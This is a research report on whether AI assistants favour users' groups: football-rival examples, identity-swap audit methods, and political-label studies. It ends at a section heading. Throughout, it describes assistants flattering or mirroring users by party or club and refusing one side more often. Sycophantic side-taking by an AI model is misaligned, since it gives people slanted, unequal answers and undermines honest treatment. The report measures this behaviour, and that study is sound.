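# Do AI assistants take their user's side against rival groups?

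## What it means for an assistant to take its user's side

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions for members of opposing political parties, citizens of countries at war with each other and supporters of rival football clubs. An assistant takes its user's side when its answer favours a group, or is harsher on that group's rival, because the user belongs to the group. Researchers study this behaviour, called side-taking in this report, mostly by comparing the answers that different people get when they ask the same question.

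Suppose fighting breaks out after a match between two clubs, the Reds and the Blues. Some Blues supporters throw flares, and some Reds supporters charge a police line. That evening, a supporter of each club tells the same assistant which club they support and asks who was to blame.

An assistant could tell a Reds supporter that Blues fans started the trouble, and tell a Blues supporter the reverse. It could also give no verdict and still favour both users through its choice of facts, telling the Reds supporter about the flares and the Blues supporter about the police line, even if every sentence in both answers is true. It could change its tone towards the rival, calling the same crowd "thugs" in one answer and "a few frustrated fans" in the other. Or it could answer one supporter and refuse the other, either by declining the request or by declining to take a position. A refusal contains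 no slanted sentence, and someone who sees only one of the two conversations will easily miss the unequal treatment.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five parts, which overlap considerably with taking the user's side. A model may present a political opinion as its own, cover one legitimate viewpoint and neglect others, amplify the stance in the user's message, dismiss the user's viewpoint (by putting the user's words in scare quotes, for instance), or refuse a political question without a valid reason. OpenAI uses a language model to score each answer separately, but detecting side-taking requires comparing answers given to users on different sides. An assistant that blames the same group whoever asks would score badly for bias without siding with its users. An assistant that slants each answer mildly toward the user's group could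 score acceptably on every answer and still be taking sides.

Some differences in how an assistant answers different users are harmless. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. The company last revised it in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In one example from the April 2025 version, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", a name that several professional teams share. If the assistant's memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco Giants, OpenAI approves of an answer that simply gives that team's roster. Here the assistant uses the user's loyalty to interpret the question, which is quite different from using it to decide who was at fault in a brawl between San Francisco and Los Angeles.

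### In-groups and out-groups

Social psychologists call a group that a person belongs to an in-group, and a group that the person sees as other or rival an out-group. In *Do they mean 'us'?*, Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied comments that American football fans posted during games. They defined the in-group as the team a commenter supports and its fans, and the out-group as the opponent in that game and its fans, so the out-group changes from game to game. For an assistant, both terms are defined relative to the user. A model instructed to play a Reds supporter has an assigned persona, which is separate from the user's identity.

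The definition of side-taking combines favouring the user's group with being harsher on its rival. The research that did most to separate the two began with a disagreement about what causes group conflict. An older account, realistic group conflict theory, traced hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest. On this account, competition for scarce resources makes people more loyal to their own group and more hostile to the other. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) accepted that competition has these effects but argued that favouritism can arise without it.

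Their evidence came from experiments with what they called minimal groups. The experimenters sorted people into two groups at random but told them the division was based on their performance on a trivial task. Each person then divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Nobody could award money to themselves, the groups had no history of hostility, and the participants did not interact during the experiment. People still gave more to their own group, although many choices also showed a concern for fairness. The same pattern appeared when Billig and Tajfel told participants that the sorting was random.

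Tajfel and Turner explained the result with social identity theory. By social identity they meant the parts of a person's self-image that come from the social categories to which the person feels they belong. People want a positive self-image, the argument runs, and they judge a group by comparing it with other groups, so they look for comparisons in which their own group comes out ahead. (Later researchers largely gave up the related claim that such comparisons raise individual self-esteem, for want of evidence.)

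The favouritism in the experiments was not wholly innocent, because participants were often willing to accept a smaller sum for their own group in order to stay further ahead of the other. Tajfel and Turner called this social competition. The experiments do establish that favouritism can arise without an earlier quarrel between the groups.

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that attachment to one group and hostility to another can vary independently. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, Brewer and Campbell found that almost every group rated itself above the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness, but the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. Brewer also cited minimal-group experiments in which participants were more willing to help their own group than to harm the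 other. They favored their own group when handing out rewards, but this bias nearly disappeared when they handed out negative outcomes.

The two attitudes do become linked under some conditions, which Brewer said include perceived threat and competition for resources or political power. Among Black South Africans, for example, Duckitt and Mphuthing found that stronger identification with the in-group went with more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English-speaking whites. Football rivalry belongs with the competitive cases. In *Intergroup Contact in the Wild*, Zhang, Tan and Lv (2019) chose basketball fans to study rival groups because professional teams clearly compete, fans can come to treat opposing fans as enemies, and fans tend to think that the media and rival supporters are unfair to their team.

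These ideas are not a theory of language models, which have no self-image to protect in Tajfel and Turner's sense, but they can help a researcher decide what to look for. An assistant might speak warmly of the user's club and remain perfectly fair to the other one. That warmth would still matter. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue that favouritism towards in-groups is plausibly a larger source of discrimination in present-day American society than hostility towards out-groups. The question about the fighting cannot separate favouritism from hostility, because an assistant that blames the Reds less will usually blame the Blues more. Asking it to describe only the Blues supporters would come closer to isolating harshness.

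### Four cases that look alike

Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or consistency. Published definitions differ on what the model sacrifices. Fanous and colleagues, as summarised in Iyer (2025), *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, define it as sacrificing truthfulness for agreement. That definition works for mathematics and medicine, where a correct answer exists, but less well for disputes over blame or tax policy, where an assistant can lean towards each user in turn without stating anything false. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, has a category closer to the subject of this report, "value-level sycophancy", in which a model consistently takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. This category doesn't require rival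 groups, since the dilemma may be a quarrel between flatmates.

Four different things can produce an answer that pleases a Reds supporter. The table starts from the case where this supporter has received an answer or text blaming the Blues, and shows what a Blues supporter would receive for the matching request.

| Case | What the Reds supporter asked | What the Blues supporter would receive |
|---|---|---|
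| Agreement with a stated opinion | Whether the assistant agrees that the Blues started it | Agreement that the Reds started it |
| Inference from a group label | Who started it, after mentioning support for the Reds | An answer that moves the blame towards the Reds |
| Fixed lean | Who started it, with or without mentioning a club | The same answer, blaming the Blues |
| Partisan text on request | A statement putting the Reds' case | An equally good statement of the Blues' case |

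Sycophancy tests commonly check whether an assistant agrees with an opinion the user has stated. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), for example, uses prompts in which a user gives a view and adds "Don't you agree?" Such agreement need not depend on the user's group. A Reds supporter who thinks the Reds started the fighting is a useful test case, because an assistant that follows the user's opinion would blame the Reds, while one that follows the group label would defend them. Agreement is not a fault when the user is right.

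A user who gives only a group label states no view on the question. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used such a cue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, opening a question with the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". To fit its answer to this user, a model has to rely on the opinions it associates with the group, which the individual may not hold. When the model's stated position moves towards the user's in response, researchers call it mirroring. In a caricature of mirroring in the *Model Spec*, an assistant asked to choose between the current and former presidents replies "I like whichever president you like!", which OpenAI marks as a violation.

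A fixed lean is a preference for one group that stays the same whoever the user is. Within a single conversation, it can be indistinguishable from side-taking, since a user who shares the lean sees agreement and a user on the other side sees bias. A model may also do both, starting nearer to one party but shifting once the user's identity is revealed. Standard tests of political bias give a model a fixed questionnaire and treat the score as the model's own position. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a questionnaire implies a questioner, and that a model may adapt its answers to the researcher who seems to be asking, much as survey respondents adjust theirs to the interviewer. Part of an apparent fixed lean could therefore be accommodation to an inferred researcher.

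Writing a one-sided text is ordinary writing help when the user asks for one. The *Model Spec* tells the assistant to argue for any point on a range of opinion on request, and gives the example of an essay in favour of limiting city buildings to three storeys. The assistant takes its user's side if it writes a strong case for the Reds supporter's own club but, when the same person asks for the Blues' case, writes a weak one or refuses.

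### How an assistant learns who is asking

Before each answer, software combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any background instructions into one text input, and the language model generates a reply from it. The same model serves both supporters, so apart from random variation in wording, their answers can differ only because their inputs differ. An identity cue is anything in the input that indicates the user's group.

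The plainest cue to a user's side is a statement in the current message, such as the name of their party or club. A name, an opinion or a turn of phrase can reveal a loyalty less directly. A fan who writes "we were robbed", for example, discloses one without meaning to. Earlier messages in the conversation count as well. If a user asked about away tickets an hour ago, the assistant has a cue to their loyalty even if their question about the fighting is neutral.

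The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or an outside developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic used Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions. A club that builds an assistant for its fans could state in the system prompt that every user supports the Reds, and could also tell the assistant to argue the club's case. The *Model Spec* gives developers wide latitude for such instructions and acknowledges that the user may not know about them. A user might therefore mistake the developer's partisanship for the model's own.

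Stored memory carries a cue from one conversation to the next. The software keeps notes or a profile of the user and adds them to later inputs, so if a person mentions a party in March, the input may still describe them as a supporter in June. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) simulates this in an experiment by placing a one-paragraph description of a person in the system prompt before the first question, as an assistant would load a saved profile. Unlike a label in the message, a stored detail may be one the user has forgotten supplying, and the user has no reason to suspect that it affects the answer.

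Language is also a cue, but an unreliable one. Asking about an event in Hebrew or Arabic suggests which group the user likely belongs to, but many people write in a language that doesn't match their loyalties. A model may also have learned different accounts of the event from texts in each language, in which case its answers would differ even if it inferred nothing about the user.

These routes can give a model information about the user's group. To explain why it would then bend an answer to suit that group, many researchers look to preference training, which trains a model towards answers that human or AI raters preferred. It follows a first stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to one request and raters choose which they prefer. A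 second model learns to score answers by predicting the raters' choices, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

Törnberg and Schimmel consider it plausible that this process reinforces sycophancy, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. How far the evidence supports this is a separate question, and raters who follow a rule of even-handedness could push a model the other way. But a rater compares two answers to one person's request. A rater who approves a sympathetic answer to the Reds supporter normally does not see what the Blues supporter was told, so the comparison does not penalise the assistant for giving each of them a different account.

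## How swapping the user's identity measures side-taking

Researchers detect side-taking with an identity swap. They send an assistant the same request repeatedly and change only the user's group. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change of group caused the difference. The design comes from research on discrimination. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how researchers sent employers matching job applications under different names and recorded which applicants were called back.

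### Turning answers into numbers

The researcher first scores every answer on the same scale. For the question of who started the fighting, the scale could run from −5 for an answer that wholly favours the Blues to +5 for one that wholly favours the Reds. If the Reds are group A and the Blues are group B, then y_A is the average score for answers to users from group A, y_B is the average for users from group B, and y_0 is the average for a neutral user, whose description mentions no relevant group.

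Side-taking is y_A − y_B, the difference between the positions the assistant takes with users from group A and group B. The fixed lean is y_0, its position when the user's group is unknown. Comparing y_A − y_0 with y_0 − y_B shows whether the assistant shifts its position more for one group than for the other.

Suppose y_A = 3, y_B = −1 and y_0 = 0. Side-taking is 3 − (−1) = 4, and there is no fixed lean. Mentioning the Reds moves the answer 3 points towards the Reds, while mentioning the Blues moves it only 1 point towards the Blues. The two shifts always add up to the side-taking score, so the total alone does not show which group's supporters the assistant accommodates more. A negative total would mean that the assistant argues against its users' groups.

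Here is the same calculation for this assistant and three others, all invented:

| Assistant | y_A | y_B | y_0 | Side-taking | Shift for Reds user | Shift for Blues user | Average of y_A and y_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends further for the Reds | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Flatters both sides equally | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fixed lean only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
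| Fixed lean and side-taking | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The assistant that flatters both sides equally has the highest side-taking score in the table, but its answers average zero, so an audit that reported only average positions would rank it as the fairest of the four. Timoneda makes the same point about views on abortion. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that mirrors each user can all average 5.

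Unequal shifts need careful interpretation because answers can't move past the ends of the scale. If y_0 were already 4, telling the assistant that the user supports the Reds could raise the score by at most 1 point. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, a conservative Republican label moved answers about eight times as far as a progressive Democrat label, but all six models started on the left and had less room to move further that way.

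The scores usually come from an AI judge. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had three judge models place each answer between −10 (left) and +10 (right), then subtracted the score of the answer the tested model gave when it was told nothing about the user. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, instead showed a judge two answers side by side. Their main test swaps the aggressor and the target in an invented war crime, and a smaller one varies the user's nationality. The judge rates how inconsistent the two answers are in five respects, such as wording and the assignment of responsibility, and identifies the country treated more favorably. A side-by-side comparison can detect a difference as small as one extra "potentially", but it doesn't place either answer on a scale by itself.

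### Separating praise from hostility

A single score for how much an answer favors one club over the other doesn't distinguish excusing the Reds from blaming the Blues. Suppose the answer given to a neutral user scores 0 for its portrayal of each club. One assistant tells a Reds supporter that the Reds behaved admirably (+3) and describes the Blues as it would to anyone else (0). Another describes the Reds neutrally (0) and calls the Blues thugs (−3). Both answers favor the Reds by 3 points, but only the second is hostile to the Blues. Researchers can tell the two apart only by scoring the user's group and its rival separately, each against the answer given to the neutral user.

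In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave the group identity to the model instead of the user. They told each of 12 models that it belonged to "Group Blue", then showed it a wrong answer that seven other participants agreed on. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when no groups were mentioned, 16.4% when the seven belonged to Group Blue, and 4.2% when they belonged to Group Green. The 12.2-point gap between the two groups combines about 3 points from favoring the in-group with about 9 from discounting the out-group, a split that the gap alone doesn't show. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) also scores solidarity with the in-group and hostility to the out-group separately.

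### Choosing the users and their groups

An assistant may change its answer in response to any description of the user. A neutral-user control guards against mistaking this for side-taking. Abboud and colleagues compared a user who writes "I'm a law student" with one who adds a country. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the user as a university researcher, the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within 5 percentage points of its level with no introduction. The large shifts they found when the user was labeled a Republican were therefore not a reaction to introductions in general.

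But a user who gives no description is not automatically neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the Democrat-leaning option 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive Democrat. When asked to describe this person, they nearly always said it was a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. A model's stated reasons may not match what produced its answer, but the result fits their argument about inferred researchers and is a reason to be cautious about the neutral score, y_0. The side-taking measure, y_A − y_B, is safer because it does not use y_0.

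Real group names carry other associations. Support for a particular club, for example, can suggest a city, a social class or a religion, and an assistant might be reacting to any of these. Invented groups remove most of them. When Soffer and colleagues swapped the colours of their two groups, the results changed by less than 1%. But invented names can still carry connotations. Abboud and colleagues used made-up countries as controls, and among the pairs of answers that favoured one side, 28 favoured Aurelia and 9 favoured Ferrum. Researchers should therefore swap invented names too.

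Models may also recognise the experiment. In Bose (2026), *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B divided points between minimal groups, the arbitrary groups that Tajfel and Turner made famous. Telling the model which study it was taking part in raised its refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups had their textbook names, after the painters Klee and Kandinsky. With nonsense names assigned by coin flip, the same information lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Null results with invented groups are also weak evidence about real rivalries, because a model can't have learned the grievances of a group that doesn't exist.

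A user's group and a user's opinion can each change a model's answer, and people often reveal both at once. To separate the two effects, Fu and colleagues tested 13 models in four conditions: no information about the user, a description of the user's political group, a stated opinion with no group, and both together. Models whose answers shifted more with the group description tended to shift less with the opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Changing the group from left to right shifted Kimi K2.5's answers by 15.8 points, while changing the opinion from left to right shifted them by 5.2 points in the opposite direction. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have missed most of Kimi's response to the user's identity. For Llama 3.3 70B, the shifts were 4.6 points for the group and 10.3 for the opinion.

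When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning view, Kimi's answers still moved 6.9 points to the right. The judges agreed less in this condition, so the exact figure is uncertain. The user descriptions summarised each group's demographic and political profile, so the models had less to infer than they would have from "I'm a Republican" alone.

### Controlling the judge

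An AI judge that knows who asked may treat an answer as suitable for that user and overlook its slant. Abboud and colleagues therefore removed the line about the user before judging, and Fu and colleagues showed their judges the political question, the background facts and the answer, but not the user's opinion. The answer itself can still reveal the user's identity, for instance by opening with "As a fellow Reds fan". To prevent this, Fu and colleagues told the models not to mention the user's social category, which made the test somewhat less realistic.

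The judge may itself be biased about the groups in dispute. To test this, Abboud and colleagues replaced country names with "Country X" and "Country Y" and had the answers judged again. The average inconsistency score fell by only 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 15, but the judgments of who benefited changed more. In the pairs judged to favour one side, South Korea came out ahead 84% of the time with names visible and 65% with names hidden. For the United States, the figure fell from 79% to 54%. The researchers could not tell whether the names had triggered prejudice in the judge or useful background knowledge. Either way, judges that can see the names are more reliable on how much two answers differ than on which side the difference helps.

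A judge may also favour whichever answer it reads first, so Abboud and colleagues had every pair judged in both orders and averaged the results. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same total both times in only 44% of pairs. In multiple-choice tests, the way options are labelled can similarly change the answers of the model being tested. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), one model answered "unknown" to 1.25% of ambiguous questions about rich and poor people when letters marked the options, and to 14.34% when the words "poor", "rich" and "unknown" replaced the letters.

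A judge can also try to guess why two answers differ, which the instructions in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) forbid. The judge grades only how much the substance of an answer changed after the researchers removed the user's identity. The researchers establish the cause by averaging over many such comparisons.

### Random variation and refusals

Averaging is necessary because an assistant can answer the same person differently each time. Suppose single answers to the fighting question vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With n answers per group, the standard error of y_A − y_B is 2 × √(2/n). With one answer per group, that is 2.8 points, so the side-taking score of 4 in the worked example could easily be luck. With 50 answers per group, it is 0.4 points, and luck can no longer plausibly explain the score. Timoneda originally planned 3 conversations for each combination of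 system, topic and type of user, but raised this to 50 before the main analysis.

Repetition helps less when a study measures the size of a difference and ignores its direction, because differences caused by chance then no longer cancel out. To measure this baseline difference, Abboud and colleagues added the word "Please" to the start of a prompt and changed nothing else. The two answers differed by 2.54 points on average, compared with 3.78 when the countries swapped roles in the same scenarios. About two-thirds of the apparent unequal treatment would therefore have appeared without any swap.

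Standardised effect sizes can mislead in another way. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, warns against dividing the average shift by how much the shift varies between respondents, because a model that moves every answer by the same tiny amount would appear to show a large effect.

The way researchers score refusals can make an assistant appear to take sides or hide unequal treatment. Suppose an assistant gives every user it answers the same pro-Reds verdict, scored 4, but refuses half of the Blues supporters. If the researcher scores each refusal as a neutral 0, y_B falls to 2 and the assistant seems to mirror its users, although its verdict never changed. If the researcher discards the refusals, y_A and y_B are both 4 and the scores don't show the unequal treatment. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting each group's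 refusal rate next to the score of the answers it received. Timoneda does this, and also counts answers that take no position as refusals.

Studies differ in how they handle refusals. Fu and colleagues left them out of their averages. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reran prompts that a model had refused but also reported the initial refusal rates, which ranged from under 1% for some models to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt included a short biography of the user. Bose's software at first misfiled refusals as unreadable output because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model's responses contained curly ones.

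### When each party tells the story

A related design changes the narrator's point of view instead of the group label. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum had decided that the poster was not at fault. GPT-4o retold each story from the other party's side. Each of 11 models then judged both versions and could answer only that the narrator was or was not at fault. The score is the share of pairs in which the model found neither narrator at fault.

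When a model clears someone the forum condemned, it may be flattering the user or applying different moral standards. Scoring both parties' accounts as a pair helps distinguish the two, which a single verdict cannot do. A model applying different standards should blame the other party when that party tells the story. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

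The 48% is weaker evidence of siding with the user than it first appears, because retelling a story changes its emphasis and sometimes its facts, whereas an identity swap leaves the rest of the request alone. An assistant could clear both narrators because each story, taken at face value, describes someone blameless, or because it is lenient towards everyone. Cheng and colleagues tested a remedy by rewriting the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer openly a party to the conflict. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. Some models still addressed the central character as "you" in other parts of the study, so the rewriting may not have fully removed the user from the story. Even so, much of the 48% probably reflects the slant of the stories or general leniency.

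Comparing first-person and third-person versions of the same account better isolates the effect of the user's role. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports that models accepted the narrator's reading of an ambiguous situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds a useful rule for the judge, which is not to count a sympathetic opening as a difference if both replies assign fault in the same way.

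Studies of rival groups can easily mix the two designs. If a Reds supporter describes the fighting in their own words, an assistant may side with them because of their club, because they are the one telling the story, or because they left out that Reds supporters charged at the police. A study can isolate the effect of the club only by keeping the account the same and changing just the club.

### Does anyone perceive the flattery?

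In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object to the word "sycophancy", which much of this research uses. They argue that it means flattery intended to win someone's favour, yet none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether they perceived any. They add that tests which give the user a persona may confuse sycophancy with ordinary personalisation. The paper recommends terms such as "response alignment" where researchers have not measured human perception.

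The objection to the word is sound, but it does not undermine the measurement of side-taking. If an assistant blames the Blues when talking to one supporter and the Reds when talking to another, it has treated the two supporters differently, even if neither feels flattered.

People still need to check that the scale measures what it should. Fu and colleagues compared their judges' scores with human ratings of 100 answers and found a moderate correlation of 0.63. In Abboud and colleagues' blind check of 50 pairs, two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than the AI judge agreed with either of them. Both checks concern whether an answer is slanted. Finding out whether its reader feels flattered would require supporters of both clubs to rate both answers.

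## Experiments that state the user's political party

The usual test of whether an assistant sides with party supporters comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). The researchers had a language model write short biographies of invented liberal and conservative users, who introduced themselves and then asked a political question with a fixed set of answers. They counted how often the tested model picked the answer that someone with those politics would prefer. A model that always gave the liberal answer would match about half of a balanced set of users, so a much higher rate means the model is adapting its answers to the user. Larger models gave users' preferred answers more often than smaller ones did.

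Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the design and have worked on its main weakness, which is that a biography contains more than politics. If an assistant gives a conservative answer to a retired, churchgoing rancher, it may be responding to the rancher's age, religion or job.

### A one-sentence label

Törnberg and Schimmel shortened the biography to one sentence, in which the user identifies as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat and asks for the model's view. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They took their questions from the Political Compass Test, the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz and Pew's surveys of American adults. The first two score each answer as left or right. The surveys, which supplied the most questions (1,540),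 show how Democrats and Republicans answered, so the researchers could check which party's supporters a model's answer resembled more.

On the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, all six models leaned towards the Democrats when the user gave no introduction. Depending on the model, 70% to 77% of answers were closer to those of Democrats. This share rose to 85% to 93% when the user was a progressive Democrat and fell to 14% to 43% when the user was a conservative Republican. Each model's share therefore differed by at least 42 percentage points between these two users, although the questions and answer options were identical.

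GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, moved furthest for the conservative user. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed from the left half of the scale to the right half. The sixth, GPT-4o, stayed in the left half but moved closer to the middle, from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the user mentioned no party but claimed to work for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, or for the conservative Heritage Foundation, the effect was in the same direction but weaker.

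### Do models bend further for conservatives?

The conservative label lowered the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 points, while the progressive label raised it by 10 to 17. Relative to how far the share could move, the two labels had nearly the same effect, so the larger drop doesn't by itself show that models accommodate conservatives more. A share that starts near 74% can fall by 74 points but rise by only 26. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the conservative label took the share from 73.5% to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero, and the progressive label took it to 89%, which is 58% of the way to 100%.

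Törnberg and Schimmel's eight-to-one ratio comes from another measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is how far a model's answers would have to move along the answer options to match those of one party's supporters. Here it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as possible). The conservative label brought answers 0.081 closer to those of Republicans, while the progressive label brought them 0.010 closer to those of Democrats.

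On this measure, a progressive label can't bring a model closer to Democrats once it already gives the best-matching answer. Suppose 60% of Democrats answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that answers yes is at a distance of 0.4 from them, and no other single answer would bring it closer. On the 30 most partisan questions, GPT-5 was slightly closer to Democrats with no introduction (0.172) than when a progressive Democrat was asking (0.186).

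The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. In a regression on the individual answers, it was about 13. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive label brought the models no closer to Democrats.

Törnberg and Schimmel agree that a ceiling fits their results, and they use it to reject another explanation, that training has taught models to resist conservative users. They argue that resistance would have made the models furthest to the left move least for a conservative, but those models moved most. The correlation between how far left a model started and how far it moved was 0.80 across the six models. This correlation deserves little weight, because if all six had given the conservative identical answers, the model that started furthest left would still have moved furthest. The size of the shift is better evidence that the models were not resisting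 conservative users.

They also argue that the default lean comes partly from adapting to an assumed user, since the models predicted that an unidentified user would want the Democrats' option 75% of the time and the Republicans' only 11%. For a conservative Republican user, the figure for the Democrats' option was only 19%, so the models' predictions clearly differed between the two cases.

But the 75% figure may simply mean that models consider the Democratic option correct and assume the questioner wants the correct answer. Two other results from the study also count against an imagined questioner as the main cause of the models' default lean. When models described the likely questioner, that person's politics averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is almost exactly neutral. And answers shifted by at most 0.035 when the user claimed to be an ordinary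 American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree, compared with 0.469 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. If an imagined liberal academic caused most of the default lean, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed much of it. The models probably have a fixed lean and depart from it when a user says they support the other side.

### Answering a partisan or impersonating one

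A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as information about the user, or as an instruction to answer the way a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that following instructions can't explain the whole shift, but concede that it almost certainly explains part of it.

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) compared how models answer when the user claims to be a politician with how they answer when told to play that politician. It used 418 policy statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online guide from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education that shows voters which parties they agree with. Parties and voters mark each statement "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". The models did the same, first with no introduction and then after a short description of one of six party leaders in the German parliament. The description began with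 "I am" when the user was the politician and "You are" when the model was. Identical answers scored 1, opposite answers 0, and a neutral answer paired with a definite one 0.5.

The table gives ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the party of the politician named, as a percentage, with parties in rough order from left to right.

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
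| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| FDP (liberals) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| CDU-CSU (conservatives) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |

Prompts with "I am [politician]" raised agreement with the politician's party by an average of 8.9 points across the six politicians, and prompts with "You are [politician]" raised it by 8.6. In the published version of *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) conclude that the models are responding to a persona, which they consider steerability rather than sycophancy.

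The similar averages are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, since two different processes may produce shifts of the same size. The averages also hide differences for individual politicians. For Friedrich Merz of the CDU, agreement rose by 8.7 points when he was the user and by 13.1 when the model played him. For the leader of the Left, it rose by 10.3 points as the user and 6.6 as the role. Repeated runs typically varied by only about 1 point. Whichever process explains the change, a conservative and a Green get different answers.

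Left-wing politicians moved ChatGPT-3.5 about as far as right-wing ones did. The model's agreement with the Greens started at 63.5%, which left room to move in either direction. This supports the idea that a ceiling effect explains the lopsided American results, although ChatGPT-3.5 is much older than the models in the American study.

The model also adapted only partly to the user. When the user was Alice Weidel of the AfD, its answers still matched the positions of the CDU-CSU and the FDP (about 63% each) more than those of Weidel's own party (54.6%). A famous name also provides more information than a party label, because ChatGPT-3.5's training data may have included what these politicians had said about some of the statements. The results therefore don't show how the model would answer an unknown AfD voter.

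### Politics compared with race, age and education

*Framing the Narrative* introduces POLI-SHIFT, a set of tests that also uses biographies but varies each part independently. Its 2,700 user profiles combine different political views, races, genders, ages and levels of education. One user might be a liberal Black man in his 40s who finished secondary school, and another might be the same man as a conservative. Each biography comes before a question whose wording stays the same. The questions cover subjects such as climate, immigration and gun control, and are based on national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia.

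All eight models with enough usable answers moved towards the user. Among models with publicly available weights, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.83 points on a five-point scale for Command A to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The two closed models had smaller gaps, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both came out in autumn 2026 and are the most recent models in this group of studies. Their smaller gaps don't establish that newer models side less with their users, because the researchers ran both with reasoning switched off, and the reasoning models had moved furthest in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests.

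Stated ideology accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation in a model's answers, after setting aside variation that other factors explained. Race, gender, age and education, which were also in the biography, each accounted for less than 2%. A user who mentions only being a young graduate can therefore expect little political tailoring on questions like these. The result also makes it more likely that politics, rather than incidental detail, drove the adaptation Perez and colleagues found.

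The biographies state an ideology rather than a party, and the word for an ideology can mean different things in different countries. In Australia, for example, the Liberal Party is the main centre-right party. Soares and colleagues (2026) tested a large set of models on Brazilian politics and, according to *Framing the Narrative*, also found that answers moved towards the left-wing or right-wing views that users declared.

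Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is missing from these results because it gave a usable rating for only 59% of the biography prompts, even after up to five retries. It failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals, which is itself a difference in treatment.

People also reveal their politics through vocabulary. In another part of the study, the researchers asked models whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after an "unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" in response to a "special military operation". Across many such pairs, open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of cases when the wording changed, and closed models in 4.2%. This is weaker evidence of side-taking than responses to a stated ideology. Loaded words hint at who is asking, but they also change the question, and someone could consistently support aid to a government while opposing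 aid to a regime.

### When the label and the opinion conflict

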